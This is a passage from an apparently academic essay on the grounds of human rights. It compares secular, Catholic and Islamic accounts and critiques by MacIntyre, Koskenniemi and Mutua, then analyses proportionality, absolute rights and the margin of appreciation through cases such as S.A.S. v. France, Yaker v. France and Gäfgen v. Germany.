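Wolterstorff (2009), in *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, considers the usual candidates for what gives human beings their worth. One is the capacity to act for reasons, but some of the higher animals seem to have that too. Requiring a harder capacity, such as forming and revising a plan of life, excludes those animals but also excludes people with advanced dementia. Counting anyone who once had the capacity, or who will have it if they mature, brings in people with dementia and infants, but still leaves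 out people with severe mental impairments from birth. To include them, one has to say that what matters is belonging to a species whose properly formed members develop the capacity. Every human being then qualifies, but Wolterstorff thinks this feature is too unimpressive to give anyone much worth, and that a chimpanzee that can actually act for reasons has a better one.

In his opinion, appealing to human nature does not help, just as excellent design is no reason to prefer a BMW that will never run to a Ford that works. In 2009 he knew of nobody who had based human rights on human nature in this way. Tasioulas has since taken a similar position, which the argument directly challenges.

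Wolterstorff's objection to secular grounds for human rights works only if those grounds have to exclude every animal. Someone who grounds rights in interests can appeal to a baby's interest in avoiding pain, which does not depend on her species. A chimpanzee may then have a similar claim, which many people would accept, but this gives up the special dignity of human beings that the treaties affirm. Wolterstorff also concedes that there are adequate secular grounds for the rights of people who can form a plan of life. If so, the rights of most people who bring human rights cases do not need a religious justification. But his objection still applies to people who cannot form such a plan. They include some of the most vulnerable people, and a theory of human rights ought to cover them.

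Wolterstorff grounds human rights in God's love. Wright explains the idea through Wolterstorff's example of a child who is attached to a worn-out teddy bear. Nothing about the bear itself makes it valuable, but the child's love gives it a worth that other people should respect. In his view, God similarly loves every human being equally and permanently, which gives even the most impaired person a worth that grounds her rights. Wolterstorff does not try to prove that such a God exists, so he gives an atheist no reason to accept human rights. Wright also notices that whoever throws the bear away wrongs the child, not the bear. By analogy, a torturer would wrong God, and it is unclear why he would also wrong his victim. Wolterstorff answers that an honour bestowed on someone is a form of worth, but most people would still say that the torturer primarily wrongs the victim.

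### Two religious accounts compared

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a letter setting out Church teaching, is about artificial intelligence (Catholic World Report, *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). He discusses human dignity, work and the common good in the tradition of earlier encyclicals such as *Rerum Novarum*. He grounds human rights in the person as the image of God and holds that the right to life extends from conception to natural death.

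Leo's account rules out both assisted dying and abortion, whereas the Human Rights Committee gave only partial answers on them. He starts from a slightly different place than Wolterstorff, who relies less on the idea that human beings are made in God's image. If that image consists in the power to reason, it raises the same difficulty about people who cannot reason. If it consists in something every embryo has, Leo's conclusion about conception follows more easily, but only for people who believe that human beings are made in God's image.

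A thick account can also come from another religion. Wolterstorff reports that some Muslim writers take the UN's silence about the basis of dignity as a sign of secular thinking, although the drafters were silent because they disagreed. In the Organization of the Islamic Conference's *Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam* (1990), the foreign ministers of Muslim states did state a basis. They described fundamental rights as "binding divine commandments", so that respecting them is an act of worship and violating them is a sin. Like the Universal Declaration, the text is not a treaty and created no court. But it gives believers who accept it a reason to respect other people's rights even when no court enforces them, which is an advantage in the motivational sense.

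The ministers agreed with the UN texts on many points. They prohibited slavery, torture and hostage-taking, required fair trials, and recognised rights to food, education and medical care. They also stated that all human beings are equal in basic dignity regardless of race, sex or religious belief, reasoning that everyone descends from Adam and is subject to God. They added that only piety and good deeds make one person superior to another.

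They then made all the rights subject to Shari'ah, or Islamic law, and named it as the only source for interpreting them. People may express opinions, but not in ways contrary to Shari'ah. Nobody may take a life "except for a Shari'ah-prescribed reason". The article on religion calls Islam the religion of unspoiled nature. It forbids converting people to another religion or to atheism by compulsion or by exploiting their poverty or ignorance, but contains no matching rule about conversion to Islam. A missionary who hands out leaflets to poorly educated villagers would be at some risk under this article.

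Leo and the ministers both believe that life comes from God, but they disagree about what follows. Leo's right to life begins at conception, while the ministers gave children rights from the moment of birth and required protection for the foetus without calling it a right. The Catholic Church has taught since 2018 that the death penalty is inadmissible, but the ministers accepted executions that Shari'ah prescribes. A Catholic missionary and a Muslim official could agree that God is the source of human dignity and still disagree about whether the missionary should be imprisoned.

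Such disagreements make it very hard for any thick account to serve as the common basis of human rights law. Mwamburi and Fahm (2018), in *Islam and Human Rights with Special Reference to the Universal Human Rights*, compare the Cairo and Universal Declarations and conclude that their main differences cannot be reconciled. They say Muslims cannot rely on the Universal Declaration because it conflicts with Islamic law. Not all Muslims share this view, and it is stronger than that of Herr, who thinks Muslims can develop their tradition to support a short list of human rights. But if it is right even about some Muslims, a treaty founded on Leo's theology would be no more acceptable to them than the Universal Declaration, and one founded on Islamic theology would likewise be unacceptable to Catholics.

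Defenders of a thick account can reply that truth does not depend on agreement. If Leo is right about God, his justification is sound however many governments reject it. This is a good answer about justification, but it does not justify enforcement. A court that jailed a Hindu doctor on the basis of Leo's account, or the ministers', would be giving her a reason she had no obligation to share. A thick account also does not always make the law clear. Muslim scholars disagree about what Shari'ah requires, and the ministers named no authority to settle such disputes. In 2020 the same organisation, under its new name, adopted a revised declaration with far fewer references to Shari'ah, which suggests that even governments with a common religion may prefer a thinner text.

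### MacIntyre's scepticism

MacIntyre doubted human rights themselves as well as Gewirth's argument for them. In *After Virtue* he compared believing in them to believing in witches and unicorns, because every attempt to give good reasons for them had failed. He explained this failure by arguing that people can reason well about morality only within a tradition, meaning a shared way of life with its own concepts, virtues and standards of argument. He thought modern societies have fragments of several traditions, so people keep using moral words after losing the background that gave those words their meaning.

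MacIntyre thought Maritain had underestimated this problem. In a passage Thaddeus Kozinski quotes in The Immanent Frame's *Must secular rights fail?*, MacIntyre grants that Maritain's plain, unphilosophical people may have the moral capacities Maritain credits them with. But he says that since the eighteenth century false theories have misled them into expressing these capacities as claims about rights, a notion he finds nowhere in Aquinas. Kozinski also applies the point to Rawls. Citizens of a divided society may share the vocabulary of human rights, but followers of Aquinas, Kant and Nietzsche will understand it differently, because they also differ about what counts as a good practical argument.

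Article 20 of the Cairo Declaration, for example, prohibits physical and psychological torture, as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does. But Article 2 allows bodily harm for a reason that Shari'ah prescribes, and Article 19 makes Shari'ah the source of all punishments. A judge who reads these articles together could conclude that flogging a thief is a lawful punishment and not torture. The Human Rights Committee holds that the Covenant's ban extends to corporal punishment. Both texts use the word "torture", but the judge and the Committee would disagree about whether it covers flogging.

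The two texts still agree on some cases. Both condemn a policeman who secretly beats a suspect to make him confess, and no tradition is needed to explain why the suspect objects. People can disagree about where a concept ends and still agree about its central cases, as Hart's account of open texture would suggest. MacIntyre has good evidence that shared words do not guarantee shared judgements, but his argument depends on the stronger claim that people cannot share judgements without sharing a tradition. The beaten suspect is a counterexample to that claim. Cases like his are common, and governments accused of them usually deny the beating instead of defending it.

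MacIntyre later defended universal rules himself. In a 2009 essay that Wright discusses, he argued that people can find out what is good for them only by deliberating with others, and that they cannot do this honestly if some of them threaten or coerce the rest. He concluded that anyone who wants the truth about the good must accept certain rules without exception, and he identified these rules with the natural law of Aquinas. The argument resembles Forst's, except that the rules protect a search for truth rather than a person's right to reasons. Wright thinks a utilitarian could avoid this conclusion. Excluding Holocaust deniers from a discussion, for example, might do more good than harm and might even help people reach the truth. MacIntyre would then need either to show that the search for truth always comes first or to appeal to God, and either way he would lose some of the people he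 wanted to persuade.

His view is also of little help to anyone drafting a treaty. Kozinski grants that a people with a single tradition would have a more stable political order, but asks whether anyone wants forced conversions to achieve this. If not, governments have to manage with the partial agreement that MacIntyre considers inadequate.

### Koskenniemi on conflicts between rights

Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, found a similar problem within legal practice. In a 1999 essay on rights and political culture, he argued that rights cannot reliably limit politics in the way people usually expect, for example by leaving a majority free to set taxes but not to abolish fair trials. His reasons were that rights conflict with one another, have exceptions and are written in words that somebody must interpret. Before a right can limit a political decision, a judge or official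 has to decide how far it extends, and Koskenniemi thought this decision depends on a view of what kind of society is desirable.

Suppose that tenants on a large estate stop paying rent after the harvest fails. The landlord wants to evict them and cites Article 17 of the Universal Declaration, which protects property. The tenants cite the right to adequate food in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Neither text contains a rule that ranks the two rights. A judge can call either decision a protection of human rights, but she gives priority to secure ownership if she evicts the tenants, perhaps because she thinks it makes everyone richer in the long run, and to people's immediate needs if she lets them stay.

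Supporters of human rights divided over free-market reforms in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Humanity Discourse and the Disciplining of the State* (Soirila, 2018), which draws on the legal scholar Andrew Lang. Some favoured the reforms because they thought strong property rights and other negative rights increased prosperity. Others used human rights to oppose the reforms.

Soirila criticises lawyers who want humanity to replace state sovereignty as the guiding principle of international law. These lawyers tend to distrust the state and to favour whoever can protect people most effectively. Koskenniemi, whom he quotes, describes this as a preference for technical experts who promise the best solutions to global problems. An expert who decides that open markets protect people best has made a political choice, although she may present it as a technical finding. Soirila argues that the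 language of humanity therefore helps to weaken democratic control of the economy, mostly against the wishes of those who use it. This looks too simple given his own history, in which opponents of market reform also used the language of rights. A more cautious conclusion is that the language can serve either side but is more likely to benefit the one with more power.

In a later essay, excerpted in *International Human Rights*, Koskenniemi wrote that questions about what rights are, and how people know they have them, soon lead to issues that Western political thinkers have debated for at least two thousand years. Answering these questions seemed to him to require taking a stand on those issues. If so, a lawyer who says she is only applying the law has taken a side without defending it.

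Koskenniemi's argument is strongest for qualified rights, such as property and free expression, where the law requires judges to consider competing interests. It fits absolute rights less well, because a government can refrain from torturing anyone, so one prisoner's right not to be tortured never has to give way to another's. Judges still have to decide what counts as torture, such as whether flogging does, but they do not then ask what the state would gain from it.

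Even for qualified rights, a judge may not need a full conception of the good. To let the tenants stay, she has to believe that going hungry is worse than losing a year's rent. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist can all believe that, so she does not have to choose between their views. The conflict between rights therefore shows that she must favor some rankings of goods over others, but not that she must rely on a full account of human nature. Other cases may require a fuller conception of the good. If one parent wants a religious upbringing for a child and the other a secular one, she will find it much harder to decide without a view about religion.

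### Mutua on human rights as a Western project

Koskenniemi's argument implies that judges could use human rights to favour almost any conception of the good. The Kenyan-American legal scholar Makau Mutua thinks that in practice they favour Western liberalism. In *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001), he says that the human rights movement keeps telling a story in which a savage state abuses a helpless victim until a saviour arrives, such as the UN, a Western government or a charity. He argues that the real savage is the culture behind the state, and the real saviour is a set of liberal ideas. In his account, the savages and victims are generally non-white and the saviours are white. American University's *Rethinking Human Rights Politics* (2025), an interview with the political scientist Shadi Mokhtari about Mutua's metaphor, gives the example of American leaders who cited the plight of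 Afghan women to justify war.

Mutua finds the bias even in the UN Charter. Its drafters reaffirmed their faith in "the dignity and worth of the human person", and he asks whether the person they had in mind could be someone in the streets of Nairobi or the rainforests of Brazil. The Charter also declared large and small nations equal, yet gave the great powers the main say over peace and security. Mutua calls such phrases "fictions of neutrality and universality".

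Mutua's most telling evidence is that human rights organisations treated a man tortured by his government as a victim, but not someone who died in a famine or suffered from malnutrition. He connects this with the lower status of economic and social rights. The organisations do seem to have ranked freedom from state violence as a higher good than having enough to eat, and few of them defended that ranking openly. But the idea of human rights doesn't require it. Shue rejects the ranking with an argument based only on rights, and the governments that adopted the Universal Declaration included food in it.

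Mutua's history partly complicates his thesis too. He points out that Western governments were moved to create the human rights movement by the genocide of European Jews, not by slavery or colonial massacres. This supports his charge of racial bias, but it also means that the first "savages" in the story were Europeans. Amnesty International began in 1961 with prisoners in Romania, Hungary, Greece, Portugal and the United States. Rules first made to restrain Germany and Romania are not simply a tool for controlling Africa, even if governments later used them as one.

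Mutua does not want to abolish human rights, an idea he calls noble. He proposes that people from all cultures should help build a new set of rights, because every culture has norms that protect human dignity and norms that violate it. Unless they do, he thinks the present movement will fail in non-Western societies, where people see it as alien. He suggests, for instance, that many Serbs sympathised with their former president Slobodan Milošević, whom a tribunal had indicted for war crimes, because they felt that the West had stigmatised him. Mutua also condemns rulers who appeal to culture to excuse repression.

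Mutua wants to start from the moral equality of all cultures, but he also needs to say which of their norms protect dignity and which violate it. He can only do that with a standard that some members of each culture will reject. A more inclusive drafting process would probably produce a fairer standard, perhaps one giving more weight to duties and subsistence, but it would still favour some views of the good over others. His argument therefore supports changing who writes the law more clearly than it supports the hope that the law could be neutral.

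### Cultural origin and validity

In *Foreign Affairs*, Ignatieff described a broader form of Mutua's charge, in which the West has lost its empires and now uses the impartial language of human rights to keep its power. He added that some East Asian leaders had made a similar criticism. The Indian economist Amartya Sen replied to those leaders in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), arguing that Asia has no single set of values to contrast with the West's. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka urged his subjects to respect one another's sects. The emperor Akbar defended religious tolerance in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Western tradition includes Plato and Augustine, who valued order and discipline, and Aristotle, who defended slavery.

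The modern idea of equal freedom for everyone is recent in Europe too, so Sen looked in both Europe and Asia for the components that people later built it from. He did not claim that Ashoka believed in human rights. An emperor who tolerates minorities can also stop tolerating them, and his subjects have no court to go to. Sen's examples refute the claim that such ideas are foreign to Asia, but they do not show how many people there accept them now.

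Jack Donnelly accepts that human rights first developed in the West but denies that Western culture was the reason, since medieval Europe had no more notion of them than anywhere else. In his view, people needed rights because modern states and markets exposed them to new dangers, such as a police force that can reach every village and an employer who can dismiss hundreds of workers at once. These dangers appeared first in Europe and then spread, so a farmer arrested without charge in Kenya needs a lawyer for the same reason as one in France. Donnelly may underestimate how much Christianity and liberal philosophy shaped the form the rights took, including the emphasis on individuals that Taylor describes. But even if he does, an idea that comes from one culture can be valid in others.

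The validity of a right must then depend on something other than its origin. In later work, Sen proposes that a claim should survive open public discussion in which people from other societies can take part. In such a discussion, a Kenyan critic can challenge a European assumption and a Saudi woman can challenge her own government. The proposal assumes that people may speak freely, which an authoritarian ruler would dispute, and it does not guarantee agreement.

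Mutua could accept everything that Sen and Donnelly say about origins and still object to how powerful states use human rights. Officials who protest about a tortured dissident but ignore a child starving in the next village cannot defend themselves by saying that the rights are valid for both. But this complaint also relies on a standard, namely that the child's life matters as much as the dissident's and that distant officials owe something to both.

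## Whether courts can limit rights without ranking goods

Koskenniemi argued that a judge cannot decide how far a qualified right extends without relying on a view of the desirable society. Judges usually describe their work more modestly, as applying a legal test to a restriction's aims, its means and the evidence for it, rather than judging how people ought to live.

### Absolute rights, qualified rights and emergencies

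Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, on religion, contains both an absolute right and a qualified one. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), a government may never restrict what a person believes, but it may restrict how she manifests her belief, for example through worship, teaching or dress. According to the Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the right to hold opinions is also absolute, while the right to express them is qualified.

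A *limitation clause* sets the conditions for restricting a qualified right. Under Article 18, a restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect public safety, public order, health, morals, or other people's fundamental rights. The Committee reads this list strictly. Because the list omits national security, a government cannot restrict worship on that ground, although Article 19 allows it to restrict speech to protect national security.

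A government can also suspend some rights temporarily, which lawyers call *derogation*. During an invasion, for example, it might hold suspects for longer than usual before bringing them to a judge. Article 4 of the Covenant permits derogation only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and must be consistent with the state's other international obligations. The government must also notify the other parties through the UN Secretary-General.

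Even in an emergency, governments may not suspend certain rights, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of religion. But not all of these rights are absolute. In an epidemic, for example, a government can close churches and mosques under the ordinary limitation clause on freedom of religion if that is necessary to protect health.

Article 4's list of rights that cannot be suspended is only partly a ranking of goods. It includes the right not to be jailed for failing to fulfil a contract but leaves out the right not to be detained arbitrarily, which most people would think matters more. The Committee explained in General Comment No. 29 (2001) that some rights are on the list because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. Jailing debtors, for example, would not help a country repel an invasion. Drafters can therefore make some rights immune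 from suspension without deciding how important they are. That reason would not have been enough to include the ban on torture, since a government may believe that torturing someone will save lives.

### The proportionality test

When someone complains that a restriction violates a qualified right, most courts use some version of the proportionality test. Suppose a city bans loudspeakers at places of worship so that residents can sleep, and a mosque challenges the ban. A judge would ask six questions:

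1. Does the ban restrict a protected right? It does, because the call to prayer is a manifestation of religion.
2. Does a law that people can find and understand authorise it?
3. Does it pursue an aim that the limitation clause allows? Here the aim is residents' health.
4. Can it achieve that aim? It cannot if people are losing sleep because of traffic.
5. Is it necessary, or would a milder measure work as well? A limit on volume might do.
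6. Is the benefit to residents great enough to justify the burden on worshippers?

The European Court of Human Rights usually combines the last three questions by asking whether the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges would have to ask similar questions about a law that restricted research on advanced AI.

Value judgements enter most openly at the sixth question. A sound engineer can help the judge with the fourth and fifth, but no measurement can determine how much lost sleep a call to prayer is worth. She may also have to make value judgements earlier, such as when deciding whether a volume limit that would leave a few residents awake works as well as a ban. How she describes the aim at the third question may even settle the case. A ban at night is enough to protect sleep, but only a complete ban would ensure that nobody in the city has to hear other people's religion.

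### France's ban on covering the face

In 2010 France made it an offence to wear clothing that conceals the face in public places, with exceptions for health, work, sport and festivals, among other things. The penalty is a fine of up to 150 euros, a citizenship course or both. Anyone who forces another person to cover her face because of her sex can go to prison for a year. Only one member of parliament voted against the law. About 1,900 women in France wore the full-face veil at the end of 2009.

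In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a Muslim woman who said she wore the veil by choice, and not all the time, challenged the ban before the European Court of Human Rights. The Court agreed that the ban restricted her religious freedom and private life, and she accepted that it had a clear basis in law. The main dispute began over the ban's aims. France cited public safety and three values it considered essential to an open and democratic society: equality between men and women, human dignity, and the "minimum requirements of life in society", which it also called "living together".

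The Court accepted that public safety was a legitimate aim but rejected two of the three values. It held that a state may punish people who force women to wear the veil, but cannot use equality to ban a practice that women themselves defend as an exercise of their rights. Dignity could not justify the ban either, because the veil expresses a cultural identity and the Court had no evidence that women wore it to show contempt for others.

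The Court accepted the aim of "living together". The Convention does not mention this aim, so the Court connected it to the protection of "the rights and freedoms of others". France had argued that people need to see one another's faces to form social ties, and the Court accepted that the veil could be seen as breaching other people's right "to live in a space of socialisation". Strasbourg Observers (2014), an academic blog, asked what kind of right this was, since neither French law nor any other recognised it. The Court's reasoning here illustrates Millet's remark, in *When the European Court of Human Rights encounters the face*, that judges sometimes prove to be philosophers without knowing it.

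France then lost on public safety, because the police could instead ask a woman to show her face where there was a particular risk. Its aim of "living together" was much harder to defeat in this way, because hardly any milder measure would ensure that people in public places see one another's faces.

In its final balancing, the European Court of Human Rights noted in the woman's favour that the ban affected very few people, might isolate them, and seemed excessive to many human rights bodies. It was also very concerned about reports of Islamophobic remarks during the debate on the law. In France's favour, it noted that the penalties were light and that the ban applied to all clothing that hid the face, whether religious or not. It then described the matter as "a choice of society" and gave France wide latitude to make it. By fifteen votes to two, it found no violation of either right.

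Sonia Yaker, whom police stopped in Nantes in 2011 while she was wearing a niqab, complained about the same law to the UN Human Rights Committee. In *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2018), usually cited as *Yaker v. France*, the Committee applied almost the same test and found that France had violated her freedom of religion. Unlike the judgment in France's favour, these Views are not binding.

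The two bodies agreed that public safety could not justify the ban. Their disagreement over "living together" began at the third question. The Committee accepted that a state may want to encourage contact between people, but it called the concept "very vague and abstract". It held that a government seeking to protect the rights of others must say which rights and whose. The Covenant contains no right to interact with anyone one meets in public, and no right not to be disturbed by someone else's veil.

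The European Court and the Committee also disagreed on the final question, whether the ban was proportionate. The Committee said that even if living together were a legitimate aim, France had not shown that the ban was proportionate or that no milder measure would do. Unlike the Court, it did not defer to France's choice. The Court had treated the ban as a general rule about covered faces, but the Committee looked at the exceptions, which meant that the ban applied to little except the Islamic veil. It also considered how the police enforced the law. A French official body had counted 1,111 checks by February 2014, the vast majority of them on women in full-face veils. The Committee therefore also found discrimination on grounds of religion and gender.

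The Committee came closer than the Court to deciding the case without a conception of the good. It only had to find that the Covenant protects religious dress but not an interest in seeing other people's faces. It could leave open whether life is better in a society where people show their faces. This finding favours one good over another, but the Committee could attribute the choice to the states that wrote the treaty.

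The separate opinions in *Yaker* support this reading. Five members who agreed with the result wrote that men had used the full veil to subjugate women, and that France was entitled, and even obliged, to act against the practice. They objected only that France had not shown that milder measures, such as education or a ban for teachers in state schools, would have failed. The Committee's main text treats the veil more sympathetically, as something a woman may choose. Members who judged the veil differently thus agreed that France could not fine Yaker for wearing it, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein described.

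The two dissenters relied more openly on values. Yadh Ben Achour called the niqab a symbol of the degrading of women, and argued that society has a right to recognise its members by their faces. José Manuel Santos Pais thought people should respect the predominant values of the society they live in. He also argued that the terrorist attacks in France since 2014 had strengthened the public safety case for the ban.

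Some European judges were uneasy too. The two dissenters in *S.A.S.* called living together "far-fetched and vague". When the Court upheld Belgium's similar ban in *Case of Dakir v. Belgium*, Spano (2017) followed *S.A.S.* as a precedent but argued against extending it. He thought a restriction should address identifiable harms caused by exercising the right. Otherwise, a majority could regulate almost any behaviour based on its own view of how people should interact.

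Spano's rule would make it harder for a majority to turn its conception of the good into a legitimate aim. But people also disagree about what counts as harm. A Frenchwoman who feels shut out when she meets someone in a veil may call that a harm. Spano's reasons for discounting her feeling rest on autonomy, dignity and tolerance, which he regards as foundations of the Convention. Those values allow many ways of life, but they are not neutral between all of them.

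### Leaving the answer to each state

The latitude France received in *S.A.S.* is called the *margin of appreciation*. The best-known early case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. English magistrates convicted him under the obscenity laws, although the book was on sale in several other European countries. The European Court found that European states had no uniform conception of morals. It thought national authorities were better placed than international judges to decide what morals required, because they were in constant contact with their own societies. It therefore found no violation, though it also said that free speech covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

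The judges in Strasbourg could avoid deciding what teenagers should read about sex only because English magistrates had already decided it. The margin of appreciation moves the ranking of goods from an international court to a national authority. There is a good case for this, since voters can replace a government and different countries can live under different rules. But minorities get less protection, because the people who most need an international court are often those who have been outvoted at home.

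The European Court still has to decide how wide the margin should be, partly by asking how much is at stake for the person bringing the case. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), it refused to defer to majority opinion in Northern Ireland on a law that made sex between men a crime, because the law affected a most intimate part of private life. Most people would agree with the result, but the Court reached it by judging which goods matter most in a human life.

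The Court has not consistently used agreement among European states as a guide, although it might seem more objective. Only France and Belgium had banned the full-face veil when the Court decided *S.A.S.*, but it found no consensus against a ban because some states were still considering one and the question probably did not arise in others.

In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the Court found a consensus among most European states for allowing abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did, but it gave more weight to the profound moral views of the Irish people about the nature of life. The case concerned three women who had travelled to England for abortions they believed they could not have in Ireland. A and B, who had sought abortions for reasons of health or well-being, lost by eleven votes to six. In 2018, about two-thirds of Irish voters chose to repeal the constitutional provision behind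 the ban, so the moral views that a court defers to may change.

C feared that her pregnancy would bring back her cancer. She won because Ireland had given her no effective way to find out whether she qualified for a lawful abortion there. This part of the judgment avoids a ruling on the good more successfully, because the Court only required Ireland to make its own exception to the abortion ban usable, which even a supporter of the ban could accept.

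In General Comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation for freedom of expression and requires a government to show the precise nature of the threat that led it to restrict speech. This gives a publisher like Handyside a better chance of winning, but the Committee then has to judge for itself whether the threat is serious enough.

### Declining to say when life begins

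In *Vo v. France* (2004), the European Court tried to avoid the question rather than leave it to someone else. Thi-Nho Vo went to a Lyon hospital for a routine pregnancy check. A doctor confused her with another patient with a similar name who was there to have a contraceptive coil removed. He damaged the amniotic sac, and she lost the pregnancy at between 20 and 21 weeks. France's highest criminal court held that the offence of unintentional homicide did not apply to a foetus. Vo argued that France had violated the right to life by not making the doctor's act a crime.

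The Court said it was neither desirable nor even possible, as matters stood, to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child was a person under the Convention. It held that even if the right to life applied, France had done enough, because Vo could have sued the hospital for damages. It found no violation, by fourteen votes to three.

This reasoning works fairly well. The Court had already held that a state does not always have to prosecute a doctor who negligently kills an adult patient, provided there is another effective legal remedy. So even a foetus with the same right to life as an adult would have no stronger claim to a prosecution. A Catholic and a supporter of abortion rights could accept this argument without agreeing on the foetus's status, although both might have preferred the Court to decide it.

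The method fails when the two answers would lead to different results. In *A, B and C*, the Court could not say that the women would lose whether or not a foetus had a right to life. Instead, it reasoned that because states had a margin in deciding when life begins, they also had one in balancing the foetus's interests against the woman's. Its refusal to answer the question in *Vo* was therefore part of the reason A and B lost.

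### Morals from more than one tradition

Limitation clauses often list morals as a legitimate aim, which seems to let governments enforce the majority's conception of the good. In General Comment No. 22, the UN Human Rights Committee tried to prevent this. It said that because ideas about morals come from many social, philosophical and religious traditions, a government may not restrict religious practice based on principles that come exclusively from one of them. In General Comment No. 34, it applied the same rule to speech and added that governments must respect the universality of human rights and the principle of non-discrimination.

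The Committee was once closer to the approach in *Handyside*. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), it accepted that Finland's state broadcaster could censor programmes about homosexuality, reasoning that no universal moral standard existed and national authorities needed some discretion. *From ‘Margin of Discretion’ to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination* (2022) examines how its approach changed. In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), the Committee ruled in favour of a woman whom a Russian court had fined for displaying posters near a school, one of which stated that homosexuality was normal.

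The rule against basing limits on rights solely on one moral tradition prevents a government from banning a leaflet simply because it conflicts with Catholic teaching or Shari'ah. The rule is less useful when several traditions agree. Orthodox Christians, Muslims and some atheists in Russia might all have supported fining Irina Fedotova, so the moral principle behind the fine need not have come from a single tradition. Her stronger argument was that the law discriminated against gay people. To accept it, the Committee had to decide that sexual orientation was a forbidden ground of discrimination, as race and sex are, and followers of some traditions would disagree. The Committee had largely replaced the majority's morals with a principle of equality. That principle is a claim about the right rather than the good, but it is still contested.

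### What an absolute right removes

In September 2002, a law student named Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped and killed an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt and collected a ransom from his family. After his arrest, he would not say where the boy was. The deputy head of the Frankfurt police, hoping to find the child alive, ordered an officer to threaten him with severe pain. Within about ten minutes, Gäfgen told the police where the body was.

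The European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) concerned Article 3 of the European Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment absolutely. Strasbourg Observers (2020) quotes the Court's holding that "there can be no weighing of other interests" against this prohibition. The police would have had a strong case under the proportionality test. They were trying to save a child, a threat might work, and they had little time to try anything milder. Ten minutes of fear also seems minor compared with a boy's life.

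The Court split eleven to six on both Article 3 and the right to a fair trial, according to the ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010). But a partly dissenting opinion in the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights (2010) records that the judges, the German courts and the German government all agreed that the threat was inhuman treatment. On Article 3, the judges disagreed mainly about whether Germany had already done enough to remedy the violation.

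The judges still had to define the prohibited act. The Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to count as torture, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* explains. The campaign group REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)* reports that the judges considered how long the threat lasted, its effect and the intention behind it. The judges needed some view of which kinds of suffering are especially bad, and that view can change. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the Court said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called only inhuman.

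These judgements concern what happened to Gäfgen, not how much the police could gain by threatening him, but the possible gain may still influence them. A judge who sympathises with the police may decide that the treatment was just mild enough to be lawful. The absolute ban also has limits. The Court found the trial fair even though the prosecution used physical evidence the police had obtained through the threat.

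Courts do not balance an absolute right against other goods because its drafters have already ranked them. The drafters of Article 3 put freedom from torture above anything that torture might achieve, including saving a child. Ast notes in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* that this ranking is controversial in Germany and worldwide. The British legal scholar Steven Greer objected that the boy in the case also had a right not to suffer inhuman treatment, so there was an absolute right on both sides.

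The usual answer to Greer is that a state must never torture anyone, whereas its duty to protect people from criminals only requires reasonable and lawful steps. This makes the ban on torture consistent, but it assumes that what officials do to a person matters more than what they fail to prevent. Finnis would accept that assumption, but a utilitarian probably would not. The same assumption also bears on the German Constitutional Court's judgment about shooting down hijacked aircraft.

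### Alexy, Tsakyrakis and Webber

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave the best-known defence of balancing in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). He regards constitutional rights as principles that require the state to realise something, such as free speech, as far as the facts and its other legal obligations allow. When two principles conflict, the more a measure interferes with one, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

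Alexy later expressed this as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line concerns the right and the bottom line concerns the aim of the restriction. *I₁* is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I₂* is how important the measure is for achieving the aim. *A* is how much each principle matters in general, and *R* is how reliable the evidence is on each side. A judge can score *I* as 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. The right prevails if *W* is greater than 1, the state may restrict the right if *W* is less than 1, and the legislature may choose if *W* is exactly 1.

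In one of Alexy's examples, a law requires tobacco companies to print health warnings. This interferes lightly with their freedom to do business, so *I₁* is 1. Smoking is very dangerous, so *I₂* is 4. If the other factors are equal, *W* is one quarter and the law is justified.

Alexy's numbers stand for judgements that a judge must defend with reasons, and he does not claim that they measure anything. The formula shows which judgements she must make. In *S.A.S.*, a critic of the ban might score the interference with religion as 4 and the benefit to living together as 1, so that *W* is 4 and the woman wins. The French government might score them as 2 and 4, so that *W* is one half and the ban stands. The formula makes this disagreement easier to see but does not resolve it.

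The Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis thinks balancing tends to hide such disagreements. In *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), he objects that balancing treats values as if they were amounts of a single substance and encourages judges to weigh every interest without asking whether it deserves to count. He criticises *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), in which the European Court allowed Austria to seize a film that mocked Christian beliefs, partly to protect the religious feelings of Catholics in Tyrol. He thinks the Court should have asked whether people's offence at what others choose to watch could justify censorship at all.

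The legal scholar Kai Möller replied in 2012 that balancing does not have to be a calculation, because a judge can reason morally at the final stage of the test and give no weight to interests that deserve none. This is a good defence of the test, but it means that judges need moral views to apply it. So Möller and Tsakyrakis disagree mostly about whether the test makes those views easier or harder to see. *Yaker* gives Tsakyrakis some support, because the Committee asked which right the veil infringed before it weighed anything.

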